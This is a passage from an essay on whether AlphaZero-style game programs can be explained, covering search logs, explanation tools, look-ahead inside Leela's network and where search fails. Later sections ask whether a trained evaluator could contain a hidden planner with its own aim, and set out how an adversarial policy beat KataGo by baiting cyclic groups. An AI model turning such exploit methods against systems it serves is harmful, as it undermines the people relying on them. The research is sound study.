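where $|A|$ is the number of available moves. With 30 moves and $c=1$, the weight is about 0.077 after 100 simulations, 0.034 after 800 and 0.010 after 10,000. The longer the search runs, the less the network's first impression counts.

The selection rule itself gives a rough version of the same result. Each simulation goes to the move with the highest score, and the visit lowers that move's bonus. After a while, all the moves that get visits have about the same score. Call it $\alpha$. Rearranging the selection rule gives

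$$1+N(a) \approx \frac{c\,P(a)\sqrt{N}}{\alpha - Q(a)} .$$

Visits are thus proportional to the prior and inversely proportional to the gap between $\alpha$ and the move's mean value.

Suppose a position has two legal moves whose values have settled at 0.3 and 0.2, with $c=1$ and 800 simulations. If the better move has a prior of two-thirds and the worse one a prior of one-third, they get about 726 and 74 visits. Swapping the priors changes the counts to about 637 and 163. The program plays the same move in both cases, but the swap more than doubles the worse move's visits. Someone who sees 163 visits in a log can therefore work out how much of that count came from the prior and how much from the evaluations.

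If the engineers log the network's outputs for every position in the tree, any random numbers, and the order in which parallel processes finished, an outsider can rerun the selection rule from the first simulation and should get the same tree and the same move. The outsider can also use the log to answer some questions about changes to the search. To find out what the program would have played with 400 simulations instead of 800, they stop the replay halfway. The effect of doubling $c$ is harder to find, because the altered rule will sooner or later select a position that the original search never reached, and only the network can evaluate that position.

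In practice, the search record is too long for anyone to read in full, so researchers have tried to write software that summarises it. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, compared with 70 million for Stockfish. In matches with one minute per move, AlphaZero's rate amounts to about 4.8 million positions per decision. The same position can also appear more than once, because programs like MuZero usually keep a separate entry for each order of moves that leads to it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains that this simplifies the backup and keeps the visit counts consistent.

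### Turning the record into sentences

A search tree alone contains little that a player would recognise as a reason for a move. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements* (Kowalski, Winands and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting extra statistics while the search runs. Programmers have long used such statistics to make MCTS play better, and collecting them requires no expert knowledge of the game. The team built its explainer into Ludii, which contains more than 1,400 games. A set of rules selects the most informative facts about a decision, and templates turn them into English.

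One of these enhancements, the move-average sampling technique, records how well each move has done on average in all the simulations, whatever the position. Another, the N-gram selection technique, does the same for short sequences of moves, which shows whether a move has been a good reply to the opponent's last one. In an example from Breakthrough, a game in which each side tries to get a piece across the board, the program chose the move E4-D5, with an estimated winning chance of 87 per cent. The move's average over all positions was unremarkable, and three alternatives did clearly better. But it was far ahead of every other move as a reply to the opponent's previous move, which is close to a reason that a human player might give.

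Score bounds allow a stronger explanation. When a simulation reaches the end of the game, the program passes the certain result back up the tree and tracks the best and worst outcomes still possible for each move. In another Breakthrough position, the program chose H6-H7, whose mean value corresponds to a winning chance of about 73 per cent. The bounds proved that the move wins within two turns. The figure was below 100 per cent only because the mean still included simulations in which a player made bad moves. An outsider can check the proof against the rules of the game without relying on any estimate. No other kind of explanation in the paper fully passes the second test, and this one is available only where the search reaches the end of the game.

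In other examples, the final choice can differ from what a reader would expect. In Ultimate Tic-Tac-Toe, the program chose a move with a 54.04 per cent winning estimate over one that was 0.02 points better, which the explanation correctly attributes to the visit counts. In a Connect Four position, the log shows zero iterations for the turn, yet the chosen move has 64 visits and a proven win. Presumably an earlier search had found the win and the program reused its tree, so that turn's log alone does not include the search that decided the move.

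The example from Gomoku, or five-in-a-row, is less reassuring. The program chose a move with an estimated winning chance of 54.91 per cent, although 95 other moves had higher estimates, the best of them 100 per cent. According to the explanation, the deciding factor was the all-moves-as-first score, which credits a move for doing well at any later point in a simulation. The explanation also describes 84 alternatives as "highly likely" defeats. But the search ran only 4,671 iterations over 221 moves, and 1,111 of them went to the chosen move, which leaves an average of about 16 for each of the others. The perfect and hopeless estimates therefore probably come from a handful of simulations, too few to support the template's confident wording.

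Explanations of this kind mostly bear on the first test, reconstruction, because they show which number decided the choice and how the alternatives compared. Kowalski and colleagues acknowledge that the enhancements often change the behaviour of the search drastically. In the Gomoku game, the extra statistic helped to select the move that it was later used to explain. Making a program's records more explainable may therefore turn it into a different program. Some of the methods would also have less information to use in AlphaZero, whose simulations stop at the network's evaluation instead of continuing to the end of the game. The paper is a proof of concept, with worked examples and no study of whether the explanations helped anyone.

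### Asking the tree questions

Another approach lets people ask about a decision and uses the tree to answer. One version, which An and colleagues published in 2024, uses computation tree logic, a formal language for statements about branching futures, such as "there is a path from here that reaches the goal" or "on every path from here, the robot stays out of the holes". A program can check such a statement against a stored tree, and the answer is exact for that tree. However, "every path" then means every path that the search recorded, so the second statement could be true of the tree even if the untried move in the worked example led straight into a hole.

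Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, describe the cost of this method and of LogiEx, a related system. Experts have to prepare the categories of question, the logical templates, and variables and scoring functions that suit the particular problem, and even a small change to the problem can mean doing some of it again. (Ayan Mukhopadhyay is a co-author of both the 2024 and the 2026 work, so this isn't criticism from a rival camp.)

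Lu and colleagues use a language model, Llama 3.3, for most of the explanation process. The planner saves its tree at each decision. When a user types a question, the language model converts it into a structured form that specifies its type and the state, action or path it concerns. A second component checks whether the tree has enough evidence for an answer. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point. The language model then writes an explanation from the visit counts, values and estimates of risk.

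If a user asked about a move the search hadn't tried, the system could run the extra simulations to find out how good it was. The results wouldn't explain the original decision, even if they showed that the move was terrible. The program avoided the move because its prior was low, and would have done so even if the move had been brilliant. An honest answer to "why not?" has to separate what the search found at the time from what it found after the user asked.

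The team tested the system on FrozenLake, a small grid in which an agent crosses slippery ice to a goal while trying not to slide into holes. They wrote 21 questions, each paired with a stored tree. The model identified the state correctly in 20 cases and the type of question in 18, but the action in only 15. The check for sufficient evidence was right all 21 times, though it used hand-written rules with a person involved. The team didn't evaluate the extra simulations separately. In the final answers, they looked for the agent's decision, the risk figures and the action that the user had asked about, and 15 of the 21 explanations passed all the checks that applied. (The paper's text and its table disagree slightly about the individual checks.)

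A sample answer suggests that even this result is too favourable. The model was asked why the agent had gone left. Its answer states that left had the highest average value, −0.733, from 363 visits, and that the agent rejected the move down because of its high risk, 34.1 per cent. A few lines later, the answer gives the risk of the same move as 78.4 per cent. Going left had a risk of 58.4 per cent, so if the first figure were right, down would have been the less risky move and its risk would not explain why the agent rejected it. The answer also omits one of the four directions without explanation, as Lu and colleagues point out. Checking whether an explanation mentions risk can't catch a wrong figure.

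That answer may have a deeper problem. A standard tree search chooses by values and visits, and the danger of the holes affects the choice only through the rewards. "Risk avoidance" may be a fair gloss, but it adds a motive that isn't a separate step in the algorithm. On the first test, then, the system makes reconstruction more convenient but less reliable. The what-if questions touch on the third test, but only for changes to the agent's actions in a known grid, not for changes to the planner itself. Lu and colleagues say they still need a proper study with people.

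### Debugging with the tree

*Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations* (Lam, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports a case study in which five people used search trees to look for faults in a game-playing agent. The agent plays Tug of War, a strategy game the team made with the StarCraft 2 engine. Every 30 seconds, each player may buy buildings that produce soldiers in the top or bottom lane. The soldiers march towards the enemy's bases, and the first player to destroy an enemy base wins. The team had found no earlier principled study of search trees as explanations.

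The agent's design is close to AlphaZero's, but it uses a learned model of the game instead of the rules, and minimax instead of averaging. A learned ranker proposes 20 actions for the agent and 10 for its opponent, and the learned model predicts the position that follows each pair. From each of these positions, the process repeats with 5 and 3 actions. The first wave produces 200 predicted positions and the second produces 3,000, and each of the 3,000 gets a learned estimate of who will win. The agent sometimes has tens of thousands of actions available, so the tree leaves out nearly all of them.

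An interface displayed the best line first and let users open up alternatives. Three of the system's main developers and two of the agent's designers used it together for about four hours, starting with 13 games that the agent had lost. The opening decisions were useless because almost every action had the same estimated chance of winning. The group had more success with decisions just before the estimate suddenly dropped, and with those where it varied sharply between actions.

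They found several predictions that the game's rules make impossible. In one, a badly damaged base regained health, which bases never do. In another, the opponent had two soldiers of a type for which it had no building. When neither player built anything in the bottom lane, the model still predicted different numbers of soldiers there depending on what the players did in the top lane. The agent also estimated some chance of winning after a base had fallen to roughly zero health, because the search had continued past the end of the game.

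This last mistake is hard to assign to one part. The evaluator should have rated the position as lost, but Lam and colleagues note that the tree-building code could also have rounded the health down to zero and stopped. Elsewhere they write that any poor play by the agent must come from inaccuracies in the learned components, which seems a bit too strong given this example. People also decided to leave the game's randomness out of the model, and a hand-written simplification can be wrong too.

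Because the record was in readable terms, the group could usually describe an error in one sentence and then search for more cases with a script. One script went through every tree from six lost games, looking for predictions that a base would gain health. In four of the six, the agent had made this mistake at the decision just before the moment it lost, in some cases expecting health to rise by more than 10 per cent. This isn't evidence that the mistake caused the losses, because the script didn't check games that the agent won. The mistake may also be more common near the end of a loss, when bases tend to be badly damaged, because the group suspected that the model had seen too few such positions in training.

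The study had mixed results on the second test. The group could show that a prediction was wrong whenever it broke a rule. But for two nearly identical lines, the evaluator predicted a win by destroying the top base in one and the bottom base in the other. The group could see that these predictions were inconsistent, but they couldn't tell from the tree what in the positions had caused the switch. On the third test, they suggested extra training on positions with damaged bases, but the case study doesn't report whether anyone tried it.

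The five people involved had also built the agent and knew what its parts were supposed to do. There was no comparison group, so nobody knows how many of the faults they would have found by watching replays for four hours.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) has the kind of design that could answer such a question. It recruited members of the public online and compared those who received explanations of an agent's behaviour with those who didn't. The main hypothesis was that explanations would help people recognise what had caused the agent to fail, and the study also covered their trust in the agent and their mental effort. The explanations came from a world model, not a search tree. A version for AlphaZero would give one group the tree and the other only the moves, then ask both what the program would play after a particular change, such as a larger $c$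 or a retrained value network. The tree should help a good deal in predicting the effect of a larger $c$, but much less in predicting the effect of retraining the value network.

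## What does the learned evaluator compute?

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that came before AlphaZero, can play without tree search. It runs its network once on the current position and plays the move with the highest probability. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports a tournament between this version, the full program and several older programs. The players were rated on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75 per cent of games.

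The network alone was rated 3,055, and the full program, with five seconds of search per move, was rated 5,185. Without search, the network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan (3,144), which searched using 176 graphics processors and beat the European champion in 2015. The ratings imply that the network would win a little under 40 per cent of games against AlphaGo Fan and almost none against the full program, since a gap of 2,130 points corresponds to odds of more than 100,000 to one.

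Elo has no natural zero, so these figures don't mean that the network supplies 59 per cent of the program's strength. The same paper also reports the opposite experiment, in which the team trained four network designs on the same games and gave each the same search, AlphaGo Zero's. A more modern design added over 600 Elo points, and combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more, partly because the combined network ran faster. Search and network each make a large difference when the other stays fixed. The network's strength without search also depends a lot on search, because training had moved it closer to the search's choices in 29 million games.

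### Stockfish changes its evaluator

Stockfish, the engine that AlphaZero played in 2018, has since replaced its hand-written evaluator with a learned one. It still uses an explicit search, alpha-beta, which is a form of minimax that skips lines that can't affect the choice of move.

The old evaluator was mostly a sum. A University of Vermont course page reproduces part of the code, in which nearly every line has the same form:

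$$v = \sum_i \big[\,t_i(\text{position}) - t_i(\text{position with colours swapped})\,\big].$$

Each $t_i$ scores one feature that chess players have a name for, such as mobility or king safety. Experts wrote these terms, and the project tuned them by playing test games.

On 6 August 2020, Stockfish's developers added a neural network that could do the same job, as *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* announced. NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network". A typical move changes only some of the network's inputs, so the engine can update part of the calculation instead of repeating it all, which lets the network run quickly on an ordinary processor. Its training data was millions of positions scored by moderately deep searches. In a test of 60,000 games, the new version won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, a gain of about 93 Elo points.

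For a few years the engine contained both evaluators, and in June 2021 a developer called Tomasz Sobczyk extended the command that prints them. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021), a page on a site that tests development versions, preserves an example. The hand-written part has 13 terms, each with one score for the middlegame and another for the endgame. Positive numbers favour White:

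| Hand-written term | Middlegame | Endgame |
|---|---|---|
| Material | −0.73 | −1.55 |
| Mobility | +0.83 | +1.10 |
| Passed pawns | −0.79 | −0.82 |
| Threats | −0.46 | −0.59 |
| Space | +0.37 | 0.00 |
| King safety | −0.27 | −0.07 |
| The other seven terms | +0.01 | −0.21 |

After combining the columns and making some adjustments, the old evaluator gives −1.00, an advantage of about one pawn for Black. A chess player can dispute that score line by line, perhaps by claiming that Black's passed pawns won't advance.

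The network evaluates the position at +1.54, an advantage for White of about a pawn and a half. Its printout splits this into about −0.57 for "material" and +2.12 for "positional". It does not break down the positional term any further, although that term is why the total favours White instead of Black.

Sobczyk's version included one substitute for an explanation. The program removed a piece, ran the network again, put the piece back and printed the difference. White's queen came out at 12.4 pawns and Black's at only 5.04, which suggests that Black's queen is badly placed. Black's pawn on h4 came out at +1.17, meaning that Black would be better off without it. A possible reason is that the pawn blocks Black's own rook on h5. But without the pawn, that rook attacks White's king on h1 when it is Black's turn, which is impossible under the rules of chess. Changing a single input can show what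 the output depends on, but here it took the network outside the game it was trained to evaluate. The developers dropped these piece values from the printout in April 2026, according to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260419-0510* (2026).

The network became the default in Stockfish 12. The developers had removed the hand-written evaluator from the development version by July 2023, and Stockfish 16.1, in 2024, was the first official release without it. In a message preserved in Next Chess Move's *Remove classical evaluation*, they called it "probably the best of its class" but unimportant for the engine's strength. The hand-written evaluator made up about a quarter of the code.

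Stockfish's old evaluator is about 250 Elo points weaker than the network, according to a Lichess forum post that quotes the project's documentation, so it would score roughly 20 per cent against the network. Going back to readable scores would therefore lose much more strength than using a readable world model, which the small gap between AlphaZero and MuZero suggests would lose little. The 250-point figure probably exaggerates the loss, because the developers had frozen the old evaluator while they kept improving the network.

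People still choose some of the network's inputs. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained strength from new inputs that describe pairs of pawns. But its developers also rescored hundreds of billions of training positions with a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program similar to AlphaZero. Explaining where Stockfish's evaluations came from therefore also requires studying how the Leela network works.

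### Looking for the missing terms

A network without labelled terms might still calculate something like them. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for human concepts in AlphaZero's chess network, including many of the terms in Stockfish's old evaluator. For each concept, they trained a simple formula, called a probe, to predict the concept's value from the numbers inside the network. They repeated this at different depths in the network and at different stages of the network's training. The probes did badly early in the network's training, but later they could predict many of the concepts well.

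Probing gives a partial account of the network, but a probe that recovers king safety doesn't show that the value output depends on king safety. The information could be there because it helps with something else. Probing also doesn't break the score into terms that add up to it, as the table above does.

A network also need not learn human ideas in the order that people teach them. Go players learn early about the "ladder", a capturing sequence that can run across the whole board. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders only much later in training, although it was otherwise progressing quickly, which surprised Silver and colleagues. A person can easily follow a ladder one stone at a time, but its outcome depends on stones far away.

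*Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) looked instead for concepts that chess players don't already have. The researchers searched for patterns in AlphaZero's internal numbers that separated the lines its search chose from those it rejected. They kept the patterns that seemed new compared with human games and that a weaker network could learn from examples. Four top grandmasters then tried puzzles based on these patterns, studied AlphaZero's moves in similar positions, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set.

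The grandmasters learned from examples, much as the network had, and not from a written account of each concept. Their improvement suggests that people can learn some of AlphaZero's knowledge, but it doesn't provide an explanation that an outsider could check. With only four players, it is also hard to know how much of the improvement came from ordinary practice.

### Future moves inside the network

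Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) point out in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that neither study of AlphaZero tested whether the network looks ahead during a single pass. They ran that test on Leela Chess Zero, switching off its tree search and studying only the policy output. That output is strong enough by itself to earn a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, since a bot with a slightly smaller network did so.

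Leela's network is a transformer, the same general type of network that language models use. It keeps a separate list of numbers for each of the 64 squares and updates the lists through 15 layers. Its 360 attention heads carry information from one square to another. Because each square has its own list, a researcher can interfere with what the network stores about a single square.

Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a known best line of play. They wanted positions where crude rules fail, so they discarded puzzles in which a tiny network gave any of the winning player's moves more than a 10 per cent chance. Of the rest, they kept only those in which Leela gave each of those moves at least 50 per cent and the opponent's reply was fairly obvious, which left 22,500. In one of them, White puts a knight on g6, a pawn has to capture it, and White gives checkmate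 with a rook on h4. The team counts each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third.

Their main technique is activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a copy of the board with one small alteration, such as an extra pawn, that spoiled the winning move. They then ran Leela on the original board but replaced its internal numbers for one square in one layer with those from the altered board. If Leela's probability for the winning move fell sharply, the replaced numbers must have held important information. They chose alterations that affected Leela strongly but the tiny network hardly at all, to avoid changes that an obvious rule could detect.

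In the knight puzzle, the third move takes the rook to h4. Over the whole set, patching the third move's destination square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the right answer by an average of 1.88. Log odds are $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, so this is like a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. For comparison, the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares with no special role averaged 0.55, which is like a fall from 50 to 37 per cent.

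The timing within the network also fits. Patching has the most effect at the altered square in the early layers, at the third move's destination in the middle layers, and at the first move's destination near the end. One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's, and seems to make part of this transfer. When the team set that single connection to zero, out of about 1.5 million of the same kind, the log odds fell by over 1.5 in more than a tenth of the puzzles.

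Other heads connect squares that a given type of piece could move between. Jenner and colleagues found 22 that follow knight moves, 27 that follow bishop moves and 29 that follow rook moves. In puzzles that continued past the third move, they blocked the information that left that move's destination square through the heads for the matching piece. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

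Finally, they trained a probe to predict where the third move would land. Given the first move's destination and Leela's activations after layer 12, it picked the right square 92 per cent of the time. The same kind of probe was right only 15 per cent of the time on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles itself.

I find it hard to see how a network with no information about the third move could give all these results.

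However, these results come from puzzles that the team selected to bring out look-ahead, so they provide little evidence about quiet positions. In 83 per cent of the puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually because the player has sacrificed a piece there. In the rest, the effects are generally weaker, and the single connection in layer 12 is no longer especially important.

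*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) studied the same network, which has about 109 million parameters, and grouped the puzzles by which moves end on the same square. The layer-12 head matters a lot when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece, and much less in other types of puzzle. It also matters more when checkmate is near. When checkmate isn't near, a different head in the same layer has more effect.

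Cruz also studied longer lines. Patching the fifth move's destination square affects Leela's choice in most types of puzzle, though by widely varying amounts. Patching the seventh move's destination has a small effect, and a probe for that move does only slightly better on Leela than on a random network, so seven moves is probably near the limit of Leela's look-ahead. The same patterns of captures seem to trigger the same heads whether they occur at moves one to three or later in the line, which is evidence against Leela having memorised a separate trick for each depth.

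### Is this a search?

Looking ahead along one line of moves is much less than searching. To count as a learned optimiser, the network would have to compare alternatives using an internal objective, and Jenner and colleagues say they didn't test whether Leela compares different lines.

Cruz studied 609 puzzles in which Leela had two competing first moves, A and B. Disrupting the destination of B made Leela more likely to play A, and disrupting the third move of B's line often had the same effect. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines.

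The second result is the more informative one, because the first would appear even without any internal comparison. The network gives each move a raw score, $\ell$, and a fixed formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If A and B are the only serious candidates, then

$$\log\frac{p_A}{1-p_A} = \ell_A - \ell_B .$$

The formula at the end compares any two scores, so lowering B's score by 1 raises A's log odds by 1 even if the network computed the two scores separately. The effect of B's third move therefore shows that B's score depends on how B's line continues, but not that the network compared the two continuations.

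Neither study found an internal objective. To find one, researchers would need to locate a quantity that rates the candidate lines, change what it rewards, and see Leela's choices change to match across many kinds of positions. Cruz accepts that the results could come from either real planning or sophisticated pattern matching. The number of layers also limits how many sequential steps the network can compute in a single pass, whereas the designed tree search can keep running simulations until time runs out.

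But even modest look-ahead limits what a search log can explain. Suppose the full program has just added the knight puzzle's position to its tree and gives the move to g6 a high prior. The log contains no visit to the position with the rook on h4. According to the patching results, information about h4 may still partly explain that prior. An outsider would therefore be wrong to read the log as a complete list of the futures that influenced the move.

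### Would an evaluator need a planner of its own?

One argument made on AI safety forums is that an evaluator like AlphaGo's is unlikely to contain a planner, because its designers have already built one around it. The type of network AlphaGo used may also be too simple to implement a planner. Hubinger and colleagues made a milder version of the first point, suggesting that hand-written search might reduce the pressure on training to produce another search process.

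The usual reply is that training a network to predict the results of games played with search encourages it to do some searching itself. The policy is also trained to match the search's distribution of visits, so training rewards a little internal look-ahead whenever that brings the network's output closer to the search's. The designed planner therefore doesn't remove the incentive to learn look-ahead.

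Leela fits this account. Jenner and colleagues explain that their version was trained to imitate the results of tree searches guided by an earlier network. Such training should encourage the kind of look-ahead they found, so the claim that training doesn't reward an evaluator for planning looks wrong for this network. The claim that the network is too simple is harder to judge from Leela, because AlphaGo's networks had a different design.

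Still, the forum argument may be right that the network doesn't contain a full planner. The network has limited capacity, and the outer search can handle long calculations better than 15 layers can. Training also favours moves that win games, so an internal search with a different aim would survive only if it recommended much the same moves during training. The Leela studies give no sign of a search with a different aim, but they weren't designed to find one.

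The two studies also can't show that the outer search caused the look-ahead, because neither includes a comparable network trained without search results. Other researchers have trained a chess network of similar strength to play without search, and Jenner and colleagues think it may also look ahead internally. A fair test would be to train two copies of Leela's network on the same positions, one to match the search's visit counts and the other to match moves from human games, and then repeat the patching on both. If the first copy relied more on future moves, the designed search would be partly responsible for the look-ahead.

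## Does more search correct the evaluator's errors or exploit them?

More search can do either. Suppose AlphaZero's value network rates a position at 0.8 for White, although Black can force checkmate in three moves. If the search reaches the checkmate, the real result starts to lower the earlier position's average value. Search can also help when the game doesn't end inside the tree, because later positions are often easier to judge. For example, the network may overrate White's position when Black is four moves from trapping the queen, but rate it more accurately once the queen is trapped.

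But the search also favours high-scoring options, and some score highly only because the network has overrated them. The more options a program compares, the more likely it is to find an overrated one. Decision analysts call this the optimiser's curse.

### Picking the highest of many scores

Suppose a program compares several plans that are all truly worth 0. Its evaluator adds an independent error to each plan's score, drawn from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and the program picks the plan with the highest score. On average, that score overstates the plan's true value by about 1.5 if there are 10 plans, 2.5 if there are 100 and 3.2 if there are 1,000.

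A short calculation limits how fast this can grow. Let $M$ be the highest score and $X_i$ the score of plan $i$. For any positive $t$,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[M]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tM}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{tX_i}\big] = n\,e^{t^2/2}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}[M] \le \frac{\ln n}{t} + \frac{t}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t=\sqrt{2\ln n}$, which gives $\mathbb{E}[M] \le \sqrt{2\ln n}$. Even with a million plans, the bound is only about 5.3.

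All the plans in this example are equally good, so the program loses only the accuracy of its forecast. If we add one plan that is truly worth 1 and that the evaluator scores correctly, the program picks it over a single worthless plan 84 per cent of the time. With 10 worthless plans, it picks the good one 18 per cent of the time, and with 100 it almost never does.

Rare, large errors behave differently. If the evaluator badly overrates one plan in 1,000, the chance that a search of $n$ plans includes at least one of them is $1-0.999^n$. That is about 1 per cent for 10 plans, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. An engineer who checks the evaluator on 10 random plans will probably miss the error, but a search of 1,000 plans will probably find it. The same thing can happen when software picks the highest-scoring of many language-model answers, or when a planner relies on a flawed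 world model.

AlphaZero's averaging gives it some protection, but only against errors that differ between positions. If $m$ errors each have variance 1 and every pair has correlation $\rho$, their average has variance

$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}.$$

Averaging 100 evaluations with independent errors reduces the standard deviation of the error from 1 to 0.1. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it never falls below 0.7, however many evaluations are averaged. Positions in the same branch share most of their pieces, so if the network misevaluates something that stays on the board, the error will probably recur throughout the branch.

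### Games in which deeper search chooses worse

In the early 1980s, Beal, Nau and Pearl studied invented games in which deeper minimax search led to worse moves, an effect called look-ahead pathology. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Nguyen and Ramanujan, 2022) summarises the attempts to explain it. In 2010, Nau and colleagues concluded that it is worst when each position offers many moves, neighbouring positions often have different true values, and the evaluator can give only a few distinct scores. They found that it wasn't widespread in real games, although it could occur in certain parts of chess and in variants of the board game Kalah.

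Nguyen and Ramanujan looked for the same effect in UCT, a standard form of MCTS with no policy prior. They invented games in which every position is either a win or a loss under perfect play. Every move from a losing position loses, while a winning position has at least one move that keeps the win. Each other move from a winning position loses with probability $\gamma$, the "critical rate".

Take the harshest case, $\gamma = 1$, with two moves in every position. White is to move, and one move wins while the other loses. The evaluator is perfect. The table gives the share of positions at each depth that are truly won for White:

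| Moves ahead | After White's winning move | After White's losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |

The gap between the two moves' average scores halves with every extra move of depth, because both branches fill up with positions that arise only after somebody has blundered. A program that looks one move ahead finds the better move. A program that spreads its visits evenly over a deep tree and averages the scores rates both moves almost the same. Every individual score is right, so the problem comes from the averaging.

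Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that UCT goes wrong in this way when $\gamma=1$ and the exploration constant is at least $\sqrt{N^3/(2\log N)}$ for a search of $N$ positions. At $N=100$ that is about 330, whereas programs normally use values near 1. In their experiments, though, the problem often appeared at much lower values than the proof requires. They generated 500 games for each combination of settings, drew the evaluator's scores from the real distribution of Stockfish's evaluations, and ran searches of 10 to 100,000 iterations. With $\gamma=1$, longer searches made worse choices whatever the other settings were. With $\gamma=0.9$, they did so mainly when there were many moves and the search explored widely, and with $\gamma=0.5$ the problem almost disappeared. Alpha-beta search had a similar problem, particularly at critical rates of 0.7 and above.

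Unforgiving positions are common in real chess. Nguyen and Ramanujan used deep Stockfish searches as the reference and estimated a critical rate above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 per cent of the positions they sampled. AlphaZero may not have the same problem, because its policy prior stops it from spreading visits evenly and because a trained network's errors have patterns that the errors in the invented games lack. Nguyen and Ramanujan leave open whether MCTS behaves this way in real applications, and recommend that engineers plot performance against search length before relying on a longer search.

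### An attack on a superhuman Go program

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play and chooses moves with MCTS, much as AlphaZero does. The attacker could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the weights, which stayed fixed throughout.

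The team trained a second AlphaZero-style program, the adversary, solely to beat KataGo. Whenever it was KataGo's turn in the adversary's search tree, the adversary sampled a move from KataGo's policy network. The adversary trained first against early versions of KataGo, then against stronger ones, and later against versions with more search.

The adversary soon learned to beat KataGo when KataGo played without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed when its network gave it a better than 99.5 per cent chance of winning, the adversary passed too, and the adversary had more points under the rules used. It won 99.9 per cent of these games. When KataGo searched with 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15 per cent, and at 32 visits this no longer worked. Search presumably corrects the error here in the simplest way, since the true result of two passes is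 only one move further down the tree.

The team then added a hand-written rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained a new adversary, which learned to attack cyclic groups, chains of stones that form a closed loop. In Go, a player captures a group by occupying every empty point next to it (its "liberties"). The adversary places a few stones that look dead, and KataGo surrounds them, forming a ring. The adversary then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it.

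In a typical game analysed by the team's Go expert, the adversary placed the bait at move 20 and began its encirclement at move 74. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with moves that even a player with a few months' experience might find. In games like this, KataGo's network usually estimated KataGo's chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed just one move before the capture.

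The adversary is otherwise a poor player. A novice on the team beat it, and it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level, on a public Go server. Its training used about 14 per cent as much compute as KataGo's. The expert learned the attack from the game records and, with no computer help, won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

Cyclic groups are rare in normal play, so a random sample of KataGo's games would hardly ever expose the error. Training the adversary involved playing huge numbers of games and reinforcing whatever won. This resembled the search over 1,000 plans, except that here an opponent was selecting for KataGo's mistakes.

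### How much the extra search helped

Wang and colleagues varied how much KataGo searched while the adversary kept to 600 visits per move:

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The last two rows include so few games that the difference between them could be luck, but the overall fall is real. However, 10 million visits take over an hour per move on high-end home hardware.

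The adversary's win rate could fall without KataGo judging the rings any better. The adversary predicted KataGo's moves as if KataGo didn't search, and that prediction gets worse as KataGo searches more. KataGo might also have formed fewer rings. To separate these explanations, the expert took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each where it could still have won. When KataGo searched those positions for longer, it found a winning move in 2 of the 10 with 5,000 visits, 5 with 50,000, 7 with 250,000 and 8 with 500,000. Longer search didn't always help, because in one position KataGo chose a winning move at 50,000 visits, an inconclusive one at 100,000 and a winning one again at 250,000.

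Those ten games came from an older adversary, which had trained only against opponents with up to 256 visits. For a harder test, the team took five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the final adversary with 1 million visits per move, and gave KataGo up to a billion. It still chose a losing move in all five. The team concluded that extra search alone is unlikely to fix the flaw without revolutionary progress in hardware. The team deliberately chose positions where KataGo had already failed with a million visits, so the results don't show how often it would fail against cyclic attacks in general with a billion.

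The adversary had also learned to set its traps earlier. In 25 of its wins against opponents with little search, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to escape. In 25 wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4. Each extra move greatly increases the number of lines the search may have to examine. Even short traps could require a lot of search. In six positions where the capture was only three moves away, KataGo solved five with 500,000 visits, but it still failed on the sixth with 1 million and needed 2.5 million.

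The search rule probably adds to the delay. If the network evaluates a ring as safe, it is unlikely to give high priors to the moves that capture or save it, and the time before the search tries a move grows with the inverse square of that move's prior. Averaging the evaluations in a branch doesn't help much, because nearly every position there contains the same ring. UCT is proven to find the best move in the limit, but Nguyen and Ramanujan note that the time needed grows faster than exponentially with the depth of the tree in the worst case.

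### Defences that didn't hold

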